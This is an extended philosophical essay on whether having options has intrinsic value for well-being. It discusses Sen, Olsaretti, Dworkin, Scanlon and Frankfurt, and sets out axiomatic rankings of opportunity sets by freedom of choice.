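Choice may matter because it affects how a person regards what she does. Olsaretti (2005) defends the capability approach in this way, holding that endorsing a valuable functioning is part of what makes it contribute to well-being. Suppose a man sings in the village choir because his landlord will evict him if he stops. Singing with others may be valuable, but he is unlikely to get much from it because he doesn't regard it as worth doing. By Olsaretti's definition he is forced to sing, since he does it only because the alternative is unacceptable. She argues that people are more likely to endorse what they do when they are free not to do it.

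This explains much of what is bad about compulsion without giving choice any intrinsic value. It also implies that Sen's consumer may have lost nothing. She still has the bundle she wanted, and unless losing the other options makes her like it less, she endorses it as much as before. Olsaretti accepts that the connection between force and lack of endorsement is empirical and has exceptions. For example, most people would still endorse being well nourished even if they had no choice about it.

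She also argues for protecting alternatives on the more practical ground that they are evidence about a person's well-being. An official who sees that a woman is active in her community can't tell whether she wants to be unless he also knows that she had acceptable alternatives.

The account's weak point is that people can endorse their lives because they have learned to expect little. The subjugated housewife in Sen's example of adaptive preferences may sincerely endorse her life. If her endorsement doesn't count, the likely reason is that she never had a real chance to form a different view. Alternatives would then do more than cause endorsement, because a person would need to have had some for her endorsement to count. That would bring back a requirement of choice, but only over how she forms her values. She wouldn't necessarily lose anything when a shop runs out of goods she didn't want.

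### When an extra option makes things worse

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), a chapter he first published as an essay in 1982, that gaining an option can make a person worse off. He rejected the usual reasoning, set out in Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, that someone who doesn't want the extra option can ignore it and someone who does want it will be better off.

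Having a choice has drawbacks. Deciding takes time and information, and people worry about getting it wrong. Dworkin points out that having a choice also brings responsibility. Before prenatal testing existed, nobody could hold parents responsible for having a child with a genetic condition. Once a test is available, others can criticise parents who decline it, and relatives or doctors may press them to decide differently. The parents might wish that the test did not exist.

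A new option can leave a person worse off even if they decline it, because declining does not restore the earlier situation. Parents who had no prenatal test available and parents who declined one may have the same child, but only those who declined have to answer for a decision. In Sen's notation, going from x/{x} (having x with no alternative) to x/{x, y} (choosing x when y was also available) can be a change for the worse. Anyone who believes that alternatives affect the value of what a person chooses should expect this to happen sometimes. Options can also attract threats, because robbers have more reason to target a cashier who can open the safe than one who cannot.

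Wall adds that an extra option can damage autonomy itself. Some options are so enticing that people choose them against their own considered plans, as sailors in Greek myth followed the Sirens' songs to their deaths. Someone trying to live on her own terms could have good reason to want such an option to be unavailable.

This refutes the claim that more options always leave a person at least as well off overall. Choice may still have intrinsic value, since something can be good in itself even when its drawbacks outweigh that good.

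In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen agrees that more freedom of choice can "bemuse and befuddle" people and make their lives more wretched. He discusses two ways freedom can conflict with well-being. One concerns agency, since a person who gains the power to pursue some cause may use it at the expense of her own well-being, like a lawyer who gives up a safe career to work for global justice. The other concerns well-being directly, since dealing with many trivial choices uses up time and energy that a person would rather spend on something else.

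His reply to the second problem is that trivial choices may take away a more important freedom, such as the freedom to live a quiet life. That is often true, and it is a good reason not to measure freedom by counting options. But the reply is too easy if he can use it for every harm from extra options, because then freedom and well-being could never conflict, whatever happened to people. The parents who regret the prenatal test seem to have suffered from gaining an option, and calling their earlier position "the freedom not to decide" mostly renames the problem.

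### Harmed or wronged

Dworkin concluded that having options is not valuable in itself, but that being recognised as a person capable of making choices is. This changes the subject from how well off a person is to how others treat them. Failing to recognise someone in this way can wrong them whether or not it makes their life go worse.

Harming someone means making her life go worse for her than it otherwise would have, while wronging her means violating a claim she has against you. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. The man in Raz's pit is much worse off, but nobody has wronged him, because he fell in by accident. Wall mentions a doctor who overrides a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment. Most people think the doctor must not do this, even though the treatment may be in the patient's interests overall.

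Sen doesn't say why the other bundles disappear in his example, and the reason affects how people react to it. If a delivery lorry has broken down, people may agree with the economists that a consumer who gets what she wanted has nothing to complain about. Suppose instead that her brother knows what she will buy and has the shop remove everything else before she arrives. She gets the same bundle, and the same alternatives are missing. If she has a complaint only in the second case, it is about how her brother treated her, and it doesn't show that missing alternatives make her worse off.

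Several defences of choice in the capability literature do not depend on the claim that having a choice makes a person better off in itself. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, argues that governments should give people control over their lives out of respect for them as agents who can set their own goals. She explicitly avoids claiming that such control is part of well-being. Gasper (2002), in *Is Sen's Capability Approach an Adequate Basis for Considering Human Development?*, suggests reading Sen's priority for capabilities as a policy rule to "let people make their own mistakes" rather than as a claim that capabilities are worth more than functionings. Such a rule can be right even when the mistakes are bad for the people who make them.

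Scanlon thinks a person can reasonably demand some choices from social institutions because those choices are valuable to her. But institutions can't consider how much each individual values each choice, so moral argument relies on a rough standard, by which it is very important that people can decide what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important that they can decide what other people wear. Someone who doesn't care whom she lives with is still entitled to decide, so an official who decided for her might wrong her without harming her.

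Scanlon also explains why some restrictions on choice don't wrong anyone. Legal limits are easier to justify when a mistake would be very harmful, people are bad at avoiding it in the circumstances, the choice expresses little about them, and this weakness is so common that the law doesn't treat any group as inferior.

The arguments divide as follows:

| What makes choice matter | Is she harmed if only the option she would have chosen is left? | Can taking the others wrong her without harming her? |
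|---|---|---|
| Flexibility (Kreps, Carter) | Only if her wants might change | No |
| Pleasure of choosing | Only if she notices | No |
| Causing facts about one's life (Hurka) | Yes, mainly if the alternatives were important | No |
| Autonomy as part of well-being (Raz, Wall) | Only if it happens across much of her life | No |
| What the choice expresses (Scanlon) | Only if choosing would have expressed something | Yes, if people can reasonably demand that choice |
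| Endorsement (Olsaretti) | Only if she stops endorsing what she has | No |
| Respect for people as choosers (Begon, Gerald Dworkin) | No | Yes |

A "no" in the last column means only that the argument gives no ground for complaint separate from harm. Someone who needlessly takes away another person's flexibility or autonomy may well wrong her by harming her.

### How the answer depends on what well-being is

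Hedonists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. For them, Locke's man loses nothing as long as he doesn't try the door. They can still strongly defend choice, because people who lack it tend to end up with things they don't enjoy and to resent having no choice. But both reasons concern how people feel. If two people's experiences are exactly alike from birth to death, a hedonist must judge them equally well off, whatever alternatives either had. So a consistent hedonist has to reject Sen's claim that freedom to choose is worth something in itself.

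On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Many people want to make their own decisions as well as get good results from them. Someone with that desire loses something when her alternatives disappear, even if she never finds out, because her desire is no longer satisfied. The value of choice therefore varies from person to person, since someone who would rather have others decide loses nothing.

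This desire-based theory has the awkward implication that a lack of choice does the least harm to people who have never had much of it and have stopped wanting it. Its defenders often reply that the desires that count are those a person would have if she were fully informed. That helps only if information would make her want to choose, and a well-informed person may still prefer not to. Scanlon, for example, might prefer not to choose between a friend and a stranger who are competing for a job.

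Objective-list theorists hold that some things, often including health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. If autonomy is on the list too, someone who lacks it is worse off in that respect even if she is happy and has everything she wants. Wall assumes a theory of this kind, and Hurka's and Raz's arguments are best read as reasons for including autonomy. But an objective-list theorist could consistently leave autonomy off the list and treat choice purely as a way of getting goods such as health and friendship.

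Olsaretti's view combines elements of both theories: to make a person better off, a functioning has to be valuable and the person has to endorse it. This explains why a reluctant chorister gains little from singing. But if people can endorse lives they had no part in choosing, then on this view choice matters only indirectly, by making endorsement more likely.

Losing alternatives therefore harms a person in itself only if the person wants to choose or autonomy belongs on the list of things that are good for people. Neither condition settles how large the harm is. Listing both autonomy and health as goods does not establish how much of one a person should give up for the other, and Wall declines to offer a formula even for deciding when a range of options is adequate.

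## Ranking sets of options by the freedom they give

If having alternatives has value beyond the result of the choice, it should be possible to work out which sets of options have more of this value, and economists have proposed several formulas for doing so. In this literature, A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means it offers more, and A ~ B means they offer the same. Economists usually start with a few requirements for any such ranking, called axioms, and then find out which rankings satisfy all of them.

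### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for a finite list of options:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice: {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change how they compare. If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, where A ∪ {z} is the set A with z added.

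They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Only one ranking meets all these requirements. Writing #A for the number of options in A, it is:

A ≽ B if and only if #A ≥ #B.

The proof in Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) first shows that sets of the same size rank equally. Take {a, b} and {c, d}. By the first axiom, {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. The same reasoning works for larger sets.

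It remains to show that larger sets offer more freedom. The second axiom gives {x, y} ≻ {x}, and adding the same further options to both sides shows that removing an option from any set reduces freedom. If A has more options than B, we can remove options from A until it has as many as B. The reduced set offers less freedom than A and the same freedom as B, so A ≻ B.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting "naive". Anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the axioms, and Foster showed that the first matters most by weakening the other two. If the second axiom says only that adding a second option never reduces freedom, the only other possible ranking is one that treats all sets as equal. If the third axiom is also weakened to cover adding options but not removing them, the remaining rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of three, for example,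 thirty flavours of yoghurt offer no more freedom than three. None of these rankings depends on how good the options are, because the first axiom treats a set with one excellent option and a set with one terrible option as equal.

### What counting leaves out

Sen objected that counting options ignores their quality. In Foster's version of his example, one person can choose among a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another among a bad, an awful and a dismal one. If freedom is measured by the number of options, the two people are equally free.

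A defender of the first axiom could reply that a prisoner who must eat a wonderful meal is better fed than one who must eat a dismal meal, but no freer. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, distinguishes rankings of the extent of freedom from rankings of its value, and counting options is easier to defend as a measure of extent than of value. But to know how much worse off a person is after losing an option, we need to know the value of her freedom, and losing a dismal option seems less bad than losing a terrific one.

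Suppose x is worth 10 to someone, y is worth 8 and z is worth 1. The indirect utility rule gives each set the value of its best option. A mixed rule could start with that value and add 1 for each further option.

| Set | Counting | Indirect utility | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| {y} | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| {x, y} | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| {x, z} | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| {y, z} | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| {x, y, z} | 3 | 10 | 12 |

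Counting options ranks {y, z} above {x}, although the person would do better with {x}. The indirect utility rule avoids this but assigns no value to unchosen options. Foster derives that rule from axioms that include what he calls composition, the principle that if {x} is at least as good as {y} and {z} separately, then it is at least as good as {y, z}. Someone who thinks choice has intrinsic value has a reason to reject composition, because {y, z} offers a choice and neither {y} nor {z} does.

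Under the mixed rule, a person loses 1 when {x, y} shrinks to {x}, even though she would have chosen x anyway. She also loses 1 when {x, z} shrinks to {x}, so the rule credits z as much as y, although y is nearly as good as x and z is nearly worthless. A set with a worse best option can also rank higher if it contains enough poor options. For example, a set containing y and three options worth 1 each scores 11, which is more than {x}. Reducing the bonus to 0.1 only raises the number of poor options needed from three to 21.

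The mixed rule also violates Pattanaik and Xu's third axiom. It ranks {x} above {y, z}, by 10 to 9. If we add an option w worth 12 to both, the ranking reverses, because {x, w} scores 13 and {y, z, w} scores 14. Foster gives a similar example. The reversal makes some sense, because w is now the best option in both sets and they differ only in the number of unchosen options. So the third axiom is less plausible than it looks if both the best option and the number of options matter.

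Foster describes other rules for combining quality and quantity, which Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied in the 1990s. One rule compares the best options first and uses the count only to break ties. No number of poor options can then outweigh a better best option, but {x, y} and {x, z} still rank equally. Another rule compares the best options, then the second-best if the best are equal, and so on. This ranks {x, y} above {x, z}, but it ranks a single option worth 10 above ten options worth 9.9 each.

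Sen preferred to leave some comparisons undecided. On his rule, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if we can pair each option in B with its own option in A that is at least as good. The rule also ranks {x, y} above {x, z}, but it does not rank {x} against {y, z}. According to Foster, it leaves about 15 per cent of comparisons undecided when there are five options and no ties between them.

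### Counting different kinds of option

Some economists think counting options is a poor way to measure freedom because it treats near-duplicates as separate options. Someone with ten walking routes to work has more options than someone who can walk or cycle, but the second person arguably has more choice.

Ryan summarises a diversity rule that Pattanaik and Xu published in 2000. Given a judgement about which pairs of options are similar, an evaluator divides each set into the fewest possible groups of options that are all similar to each other, then counts the groups. The ten walking routes make one group, whereas walking and cycling make two.

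In a related proposal, Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert measures freedom by the range of the options. Suppose we plot jobs by weekly hours and weekly pay. Someone can work 20 hours for £300 or 40 hours for £600, and then gains the option of working 30 hours for £450. The new job lies halfway between the other two, so it does not extend the range and, by this measure, adds no freedom. But it may be the best job for a parent who needs more than £300 and cannot be away for 40 hours.

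Diversity does not measure quality either. Suppose x and y are similar jobs and z is a very different and much worse one. Under the diversity rule, adding z to {x} increases freedom, but adding y does not. Someone must also decide which differences matter, since two churches that seem similar to a tourist may seem entirely different to the people who worship in them.

### What a reasonable person might want

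Another approach counts an option only if a reasonable person might choose it. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed this in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu developed a version in 1998. Suppose x and y are good careers, and reasonable people disagree about which is better. Then {x, y} offers more freedom than {x}, even to someone who would always choose x. If no reasonable person would choose z over x, adding z to {x} adds no freedom. This explains why y should count for more than z, which the mixed rule could not do.

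Under Foster's own rule, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. Foster imagines a woman who wants to see dancing on some evenings and fights on others. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fights gives her more freedom than a choice between two films with middling amounts of both, because she does better in either mood. The rule favours variety here without counting the options.

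Foster also turned this idea into a score by counting the options that a set can match or beat whatever the person turns out to prefer. This gives the same ranking as the indirect utility rule if she has only one possible preference, and the same ranking as counting the options in the set if she might have any preference. On this view, Pattanaik and Xu's rule is the special case in which the evaluator knows nothing about what people want.

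However, if the possible preferences are ones the person herself may come to have, the rule measures flexibility in Kreps's sense, which is an instrumental value. To count an option she will certainly never want, the rule has to rely on what other reasonable people might want. It is then harder to see why having the option makes her life better for her, unless turning down a serious alternative is itself valuable, as Hurka and Wall think.

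Deciding whose preferences count is a further problem. Costella, in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, notes that if we rely on a person's own preferences, we may treat her adaptation to a bad situation as a gain in freedom. Relying on reasonable preferences avoids this, but it is hard to define them and to find out who has them. Costella prefers to use the person's own preferences to judge whether an option contributes to her self-expression, in Scanlon's sense. This explains why an option she doesn't choose could matter to her in particular, though only in choices that express something about her.

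Counting the options that reasonable people might choose can also produce a cycle. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it from a set reduces freedom. To compare two sets, they combine them and count how many of the essential options in the combined set come from each. Suppose there are three mediocre office jobs, one office job that everyone thinks is better than those three, and two outdoor jobs. Reasonable people disagree about every other comparison. Then:

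- The three mediocre office jobs offer more freedom than the two outdoor jobs, by three essential options to two.
- The two outdoor jobs offer more freedom than the good office job, by two to one.
- The good office job offers more freedom than the three mediocre ones, by one to zero, because nobody would choose any of them over it.

Each set therefore ranks above the next, and the last ranks above the first. Puppe and Xu conclude that this kind of ranking is transitive only in very restrictive circumstances, and that measuring freedom probably requires more information.

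### Gravel's result

Gravel (1998), in *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice*, studied preferences that depend on both the option a person chooses and the set she chooses it from. In Sen's notation, these are preferences over refined functionings, x/S. Gravel asked whether such preferences could meet three conditions:

1. They value freedom of choice, where one set offers more freedom than another if it contains all the other's options and at least one more.
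2. They are consistent, in a sense that Gravel specifies, with an ordinary preference ordering over the options themselves.
3. They are transitive.

He proved that this is possible only if freedom has no intrinsic importance.

Gravel had asked a similar question, about ranking sets by freedom and preference together, in a 1994 working paper of the same title. He found that such a ranking is transitive if and only if, whenever one of the sets under comparison offers more freedom than another, the person also prefers it on the basis of her ordinary preferences. Freedom then has no separate influence on the ranking, and any value it has is instrumental.

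A simple case shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a person is indifferent between x and y, and z is worse. If one set contains another, we rank the larger set higher. Otherwise, we compare their best options. This gives:

- {x} ~ {y}, because x and y are equally good.
- {y} ~ {x, z}, because y is as good as x, the best option in {x, z}.
- {x, z} ≻ {x}, because it contains x and something else.

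If the ranking were transitive, the first two lines would make {x} and {x, z} equal, which contradicts the third. The case also fits another of Gravel's 1994 findings, that the ranking can be quasi-transitive without any further assumption. This means "offers more than" is transitive even though "is equal to" is not. The case has no cycle of the kind Puppe and Xu found.

The problem also arises without a tie between x and y. Suppose x is best and y, z and w are worse. Then {x, y} ~ {x, z} and {x, z} ~ {x, y, w}, because x is the best option in every set and neither set in either pair contains the other. But {x, y, w} ≻ {x, y}, because the first set contains the second and adds an option, so indifference is not transitive.

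### Which condition to give up

Some of our comparisons probably aren't transitive, especially when the differences are too small to notice, so we could accept a ranking that isn't transitive either. But Sen's claim is about how well off a person is, and it is hard to understand how she could be exactly as well off with {x} as with {y}, and with {y} as with {x, z}, but better off with {x, z} than with {x}. No assignment of numbers to the sets could represent this.

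We could instead deny that adding z to {x} increases freedom in any way that matters. *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2013) proposes a rule that ranks sets by their best option and breaks ties by how many equally good best options each set has. In the simple case, this makes {x}, {y} and {x, z} equal and {x, y} better, which is consistent. But the rule is very sensitive to small differences. If x and y are both worth 10, having both is better than having one, but if y is worth 9.99, having both is no better than having x alone.

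Giving credit only to options that someone could reasonably prefer would avoid this sensitivity, but it leads to another conflict. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, considers three options: buying insurance, going without it, and getting it free. Reasonable people may disagree about the first two, but everyone should prefer free insurance to both. He argues as follows:

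1. {buy, skip} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}, because reasonable people disagree about which option is better.
2. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom of choice as {buy, skip}, because adding an option never makes it worse.
3. {free} offers freedom of choice as good as {buy, skip, free}, because the other two options are clearly inferior.
4. By transitivity, {free} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}.
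5. But neither {free} nor {buy} offers any choice, so neither can offer better freedom of choice than the other.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Jones and Sugden, who had proved a similar theorem, thought the phrase "intrinsic value of freedom of choice" conflates two properties of a set, being able to satisfy many reasonable preferences and requiring a significant act of choice. In the first sense, {free} is better than {buy}, so step 5 is wrong. In the second, step 2 is wrong, because people who can get free insurance no longer have a serious decision to make.

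Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns for the overall value of freedom of choice, which includes both values. But if each of his conditions is plausible for only one of the two, there is little reason to expect the overall value to satisfy every condition. His argument is a stronger objection to the view that a single measure can capture both values.

In Gravel's case, the easiest claim to give up is that {y} and {x, z} are equal. They offer equally good results, but {x, z} also offers a choice. Someone who values choice for its own sake has no reason to ignore that just because {x, z} does not contain y. If x and y are both worth 10, the mixed rule gives {x} and {y} 10 each and {x, z} 11, which is transitive. Gravel's result is therefore compatible with choice having intrinsic value, but it shows that we cannot count that value only when one set contains another and rely entirely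 on ordinary preferences the rest of the time. We need a way to compare the freedom of any two sets, which brings back the problem of how much z should count.

### A compromise method for capability sets

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, propose a measure designed for capability sets. Each option in a set is a list of scores for different functionings, such as health and companionship. They call an option dominated if another is at least as good on every functioning and better on at least one. For a capability set A, their formula is:

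Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over all a in Aᴰ.

Here v(a) is how much the person values the combination a, and φ determines how much weight more and less valuable combinations receive. Aᴰ contains every combination that at least one option in A equals or exceeds on all functionings. With two functionings, Aᴰ is the area below and to the left of the options on a graph, and the formula adds up the weighted value of all the points in that area.

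The method lies between two extremes. The instrumental extreme is the indirect utility rule.

The intrinsic extreme considers a person free to reach a level of well-being only if her set covers every combination worth that much. The score is the lowest level at which coverage fails:

Φmin(A) = inf v(c), over all possible combinations c outside Aᴰ.

Fayard and colleagues illustrate the method with two functionings, each scored from 0 to 10, and a person who values a combination by adding its scores. Set A contains only (10, 3). Set B contains the eight options (1, 8), (2, 7), and so on to (8, 1). Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

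| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental extreme | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Compromise with φ(v) = v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |
| Compromise with φ(v) = v | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| Compromise with φ(v) = √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| Intrinsic extreme | 3 | 8 | 5 |

(At the intrinsic extreme, the paper's text gives 7 for B, but the definition gives 8.) The scores are comparable only within a row. Squaring v gives more weight to the most valuable combinations and puts A first, although A offers no choice. Taking the square root gives relatively more weight to less valuable combinations and puts B first. With φ(v) = v, C comes first. The ranking therefore depends on φ, and Fayard and colleagues leave finding a particular person's φ to future work.

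The method counts some losses that the indirect utility rule misses. The person with set C would choose (2, 10), which is worth 12 to her. If she loses (5, 5), her best option is still (2, 10), but with φ(v) = v her score falls from 210 to 120 because (5, 5) offered more of the first functioning.

By contrast, losing a dominated option never changes the score. Fayard and colleagues defend this with the example of someone who can walk to work and gains the option of going there on one leg. But suppose that a woman can have (8, 8) or any of the eight options in B. Since (8, 8) dominates all eight, losing them would take her from nine possible lives to one without changing her score on any version of the method, including the intrinsic extreme. The method's "intrinsic value of freedom" is really the value of having a good spread of achievable functionings, which a single option can provide without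 giving her anything to choose.

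## Having options, deciding, and getting what one would have chosen

When people say that someone had a choice, they can mean that alternatives were open to her, that she made the decision herself, or that things turned out as she would have chosen. Formulas for ranking sets of options don't measure the last two. A diner who orders fish from a long menu and gets it has all three. So do most people in most everyday situations, so the word "choice" seldom causes confusion.

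But a person can have some of these three things without the others. When Scanlon lets his more sophisticated friends order for him, the whole menu is open to him and he may get the meal he would have picked if he had known the cuisine, but he doesn't decide what to eat. A tourist who orders sweetbreads, thinking they are a dessert, has a full menu and makes her own decision, but she gets offal instead of the dessert she wanted.

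It isn't always clear what counts as deciding, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who is giving in to a craving she would rather be rid of, though nobody is stopping her from going somewhere else. She is free if freedom depends on how many options are open to her, but not if it requires her to be in control of her own life.

### Deciding without alternatives

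In Locke's example, a man in a locked room decides to stay and gets what he wants, but he could not have left. He could still have decided to leave, walked to the door and found it locked, so a different decision was open to him, although the result would have been the same.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which a man could not even have decided otherwise. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and waits to see what Jones will decide. If it becomes clear that Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide in favour, perhaps with a potion or by controlling his brain directly. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt thought Jones just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who had no part in bringing the action about.

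Some critics reply that Jones did have an alternative. Black needs a sign to act on, perhaps a twinge of reluctance, and Jones could have shown it. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that anything so slight could make Jones responsible. Robert Kane and David Widerker argue that if the sign is completely reliable, something must have settled Jones's decision before he made it, so it is unclear that he was free. If the sign is not completely reliable, Jones could have decided otherwise.

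Frankfurt's example was about praise and blame, but it can be adapted to well-being. Suppose Black is an anxious father who wants his daughter to study medicine and would stop her from choosing music. She weighs the two and picks medicine, so he never has to interfere. Scanlon wants his own career to reflect his judgement, and hers reflects her judgement. Hurka would have to say that something is missing. On his view, part of the good of choosing medicine is that she causes herself not to become a musician, but she would not have become one whatever she had thought. The two philosophers usually agree about when choice is valuable, but they disagree here because Scanlon is interested in where her decision came from, while Hurka is interested in what it ruled out.

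### Kim's Sunday

Locke's man and Jones are unaware of the obstacle they face, but Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, considers someone who knows about his. Kim decides one Sunday that he would rather stay at home than go out. In scenario A, he does so. In scenario B, thugs drag him out of the house and dump him in a gutter. In scenario C, the thugs order him not to leave the house and threaten to punish him severely if he does. Kim spends the day at home in C, as he does in A.

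Sen uses the example to distinguish two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is a person's ability to achieve what he values, regardless of the process. The process aspect concerns how the result comes about, and in particular whether other people force it on him. Scenario B clearly damages both. Scenario C damages the process aspect, since Sen thinks the choice to stay at home is no longer Kim's. C's effect on Kim's opportunity is less clear, because he does what he wanted to do.

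Sen's answer depends on what counts as an outcome. A culmination outcome is what the person ends up with, which for Kim is a day at home. A comprehensive outcome also includes how he came to have it, for example by his own choice or on someone's orders. In a 1997 paper, Sen illustrated the difference with a garden party guest who would love to sit in the most comfortable chair but would never rush to take it. If the host leads her to it, she is delighted. The culmination outcome is the same whether she grabs the chair or the host leads her to it, but the comprehensive outcomes differ, and she much prefers the one in which she does less of the choosing.

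If opportunity means access to culmination outcomes, Kim has as much of it in C as in A. Sen prefers the broader definition, which uses comprehensive outcomes, and he ties capability to it. He mentions several things that Kim loses in C. One is the option of a nice walk, which was not Kim's first choice but would have been a reasonable way to spend the day. Kim also loses the chance to change his mind and the opportunity to choose freely to stay at home, as opposed to the opportunity just to stay there.

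The option of a walk and the chance to change his mind give Kim flexibility, which matters to him only if he might come to want something else. If his mind is firmly made up, the only thing he could lose that might matter is the opportunity to choose freely to stay at home. Whether losing that makes him worse off is as disputed as it was for the consumer with the shrunken budget set.

Whether Kim still decides in scenario C is less clear than Sen suggests. Before introducing Black, Frankfurt discussed people who decide to do something and then receive a threat that would make almost anyone do it. One man panics, forgets his own reasons and acts because of the threat. Another takes the threat seriously but acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt held the second man fully responsible, because the threat does not explain what he did.

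Kim could be like either of them. He might stay at home because of the thugs, peering through the curtains all afternoon, or he might shrug and go back to his book, staying because he wanted to. Olsaretti's definition would not count the calm Kim as forced to stay, since the threat is not his only reason for staying. Sen says that the choice is no longer Kim's "even if he does under duress what he would have done anyway", but this fits the frightened Kim better than the calm one.

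The thugs haven't literally removed Kim's alternatives either, since he could still go for a walk and take the punishment. Sen writes that Kim cannot choose anything else, so Sen must be ignoring options that carry a severe penalty, which is sensible when the penalty is a beating. But a £5 fine would surely leave the walk open to Kim, and a £5,000 fine might not, so anyone who draws up his option set has to judge how severe the penalty for an option can be before it stops being a real opportunity.

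Suppose snow had trapped Kim indoors instead. He would have as few alternatives as under the thugs' orders and be just as content to stay in, but most people would object more to the thugs. In his 1987 lecture, Sen called the deliberate violation of one person's freedom by another "especially obnoxious". He thought it might deserve special weight even when what people can do is much the same. Their objection could be to how the thugs treated Kim rather than to how well his day went, as in the case of the consumer whose brother had the shop cleared before she arrived.

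The opportunity and process aspects of freedom overlap when Sen defines opportunity broadly, in terms of comprehensive outcomes. Both then include the fact that thugs gave Kim an order. Someone who scored Kim's opportunities this way and then deducted points for the process would count the order against Kim's freedom twice.

### Getting what one would choose through other people

Kim gets the Sunday he wanted despite what other people do. Sen thinks people can also get what they would choose because of what others do, and that this can be a kind of freedom. He therefore distinguishes control from effective freedom. People have control when they make a decision and carry it out themselves. They have effective freedom when things go as they would choose, whoever brings this about. In *Liberty as Control* (1982), Sen appraises the view that liberty consists in control.

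The distinction came out of debates about a theorem that Sen published in 1970 and called the Liberal Paradox. It concerns rules for turning individual preferences into a ranking for society as a whole. Sen proved that no such rule can do all of the following:

- give a consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual preferences;
- rank one situation above another whenever everyone prefers it;
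- allow at least two people to be decisive about something in their own personal sphere, such as what they read.

Pettit (2001) explains in *Capability and Freedom* that "decisive" can mean two things here. On the narrow reading, a person is decisive only if she makes the choice herself. On the broad reading, it is enough that what she would have chosen determines what happens. Pettit calls these direct and indirect freedom. Sen's theorem holds on both readings, but Sen thought the broad one gave a better account of liberty.

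Sen's example is an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it out of respect for that preference, although they think this reduces her chances of recovery. The patient doesn't decide anything, but Sen thinks the doctors have served her liberty well. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Sen concludes: "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

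Effective freedom is therefore not the same as getting a good result. If the doctors had ignored the patient's wishes, they would have improved her chance of recovering but reduced her effective freedom. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, make a similar point about policy. An outside authority could improve a woman's well-being and still act against her agency, for example if she has goals beyond her own well-being.

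In chapter 4 of *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen applies the idea to public health. People would choose a life without malaria if they could, but a villager can't get rid of the disease by herself. If a public campaign does it for her, she can live more as she would choose. Sen therefore counts the end of malaria as a gain in her freedom as well as in her health, even though she had no control over the campaign. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she need not have more options than before. A life there without malaria has replaced a life there with it, rather than becoming a second option.

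Sri Lanka's history shows how much public action of this kind might achieve. In the 1987 lecture, Sen reports that the country introduced free or subsidised food in 1942 and greatly expanded its medical services during the 1940s, partly to fight malaria. Between 1940 and 1950, the number of doctors, nurses and assistant medical practitioners rose from 271 to 357 per million people, and the annual death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand. So much changed at once that we can't tell from these figures how much each measure contributed.

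In another of Sen's examples, the state took over decisions that households had made. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose by more than six years between 1911 and 1921, and again between 1941 and 1951. In the other decades from 1901 to 1960, it rose by between one and about four years. Sen attributes the larger gains to the planned distribution of food and medical care during and after the world wars, including rationing and the National Health Service. Antibiotics also came into use in the 1940s, so rationing can't explain all of the gain in that decade. But if Sen is even partly right, planned distribution gave British families more freedom to live long lives while reducing their control over what they ate.

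Life expectancy measures how long people live rather than what they can choose, but Sen treats it as an indicator of freedom because almost everyone who can live longer chooses to. He is probably right about long life, but the inference wouldn't work for functionings that people often turn down. For example, we can't tell from a high marriage rate whether people were free to stay single.

### Cohen's objection

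The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen used "capability" for two different things. In an essay in *The Quality of Life* (1993), a collection edited by Nussbaum and Sen, he agreed with Sen that egalitarians should look at what goods do for people. Goods can make people able to do things, as a bicycle does, but they can also put people into desirable states without requiring them to do anything.

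Cohen called the states that goods produce in people "midfare", because they come between having the goods and getting satisfaction from them. In one of his examples, food nourishes a baby just as it nourishes an adult, so both get midfare. But only the adult can feed himself, so the baby's nourishment does not come from exercising a capability.

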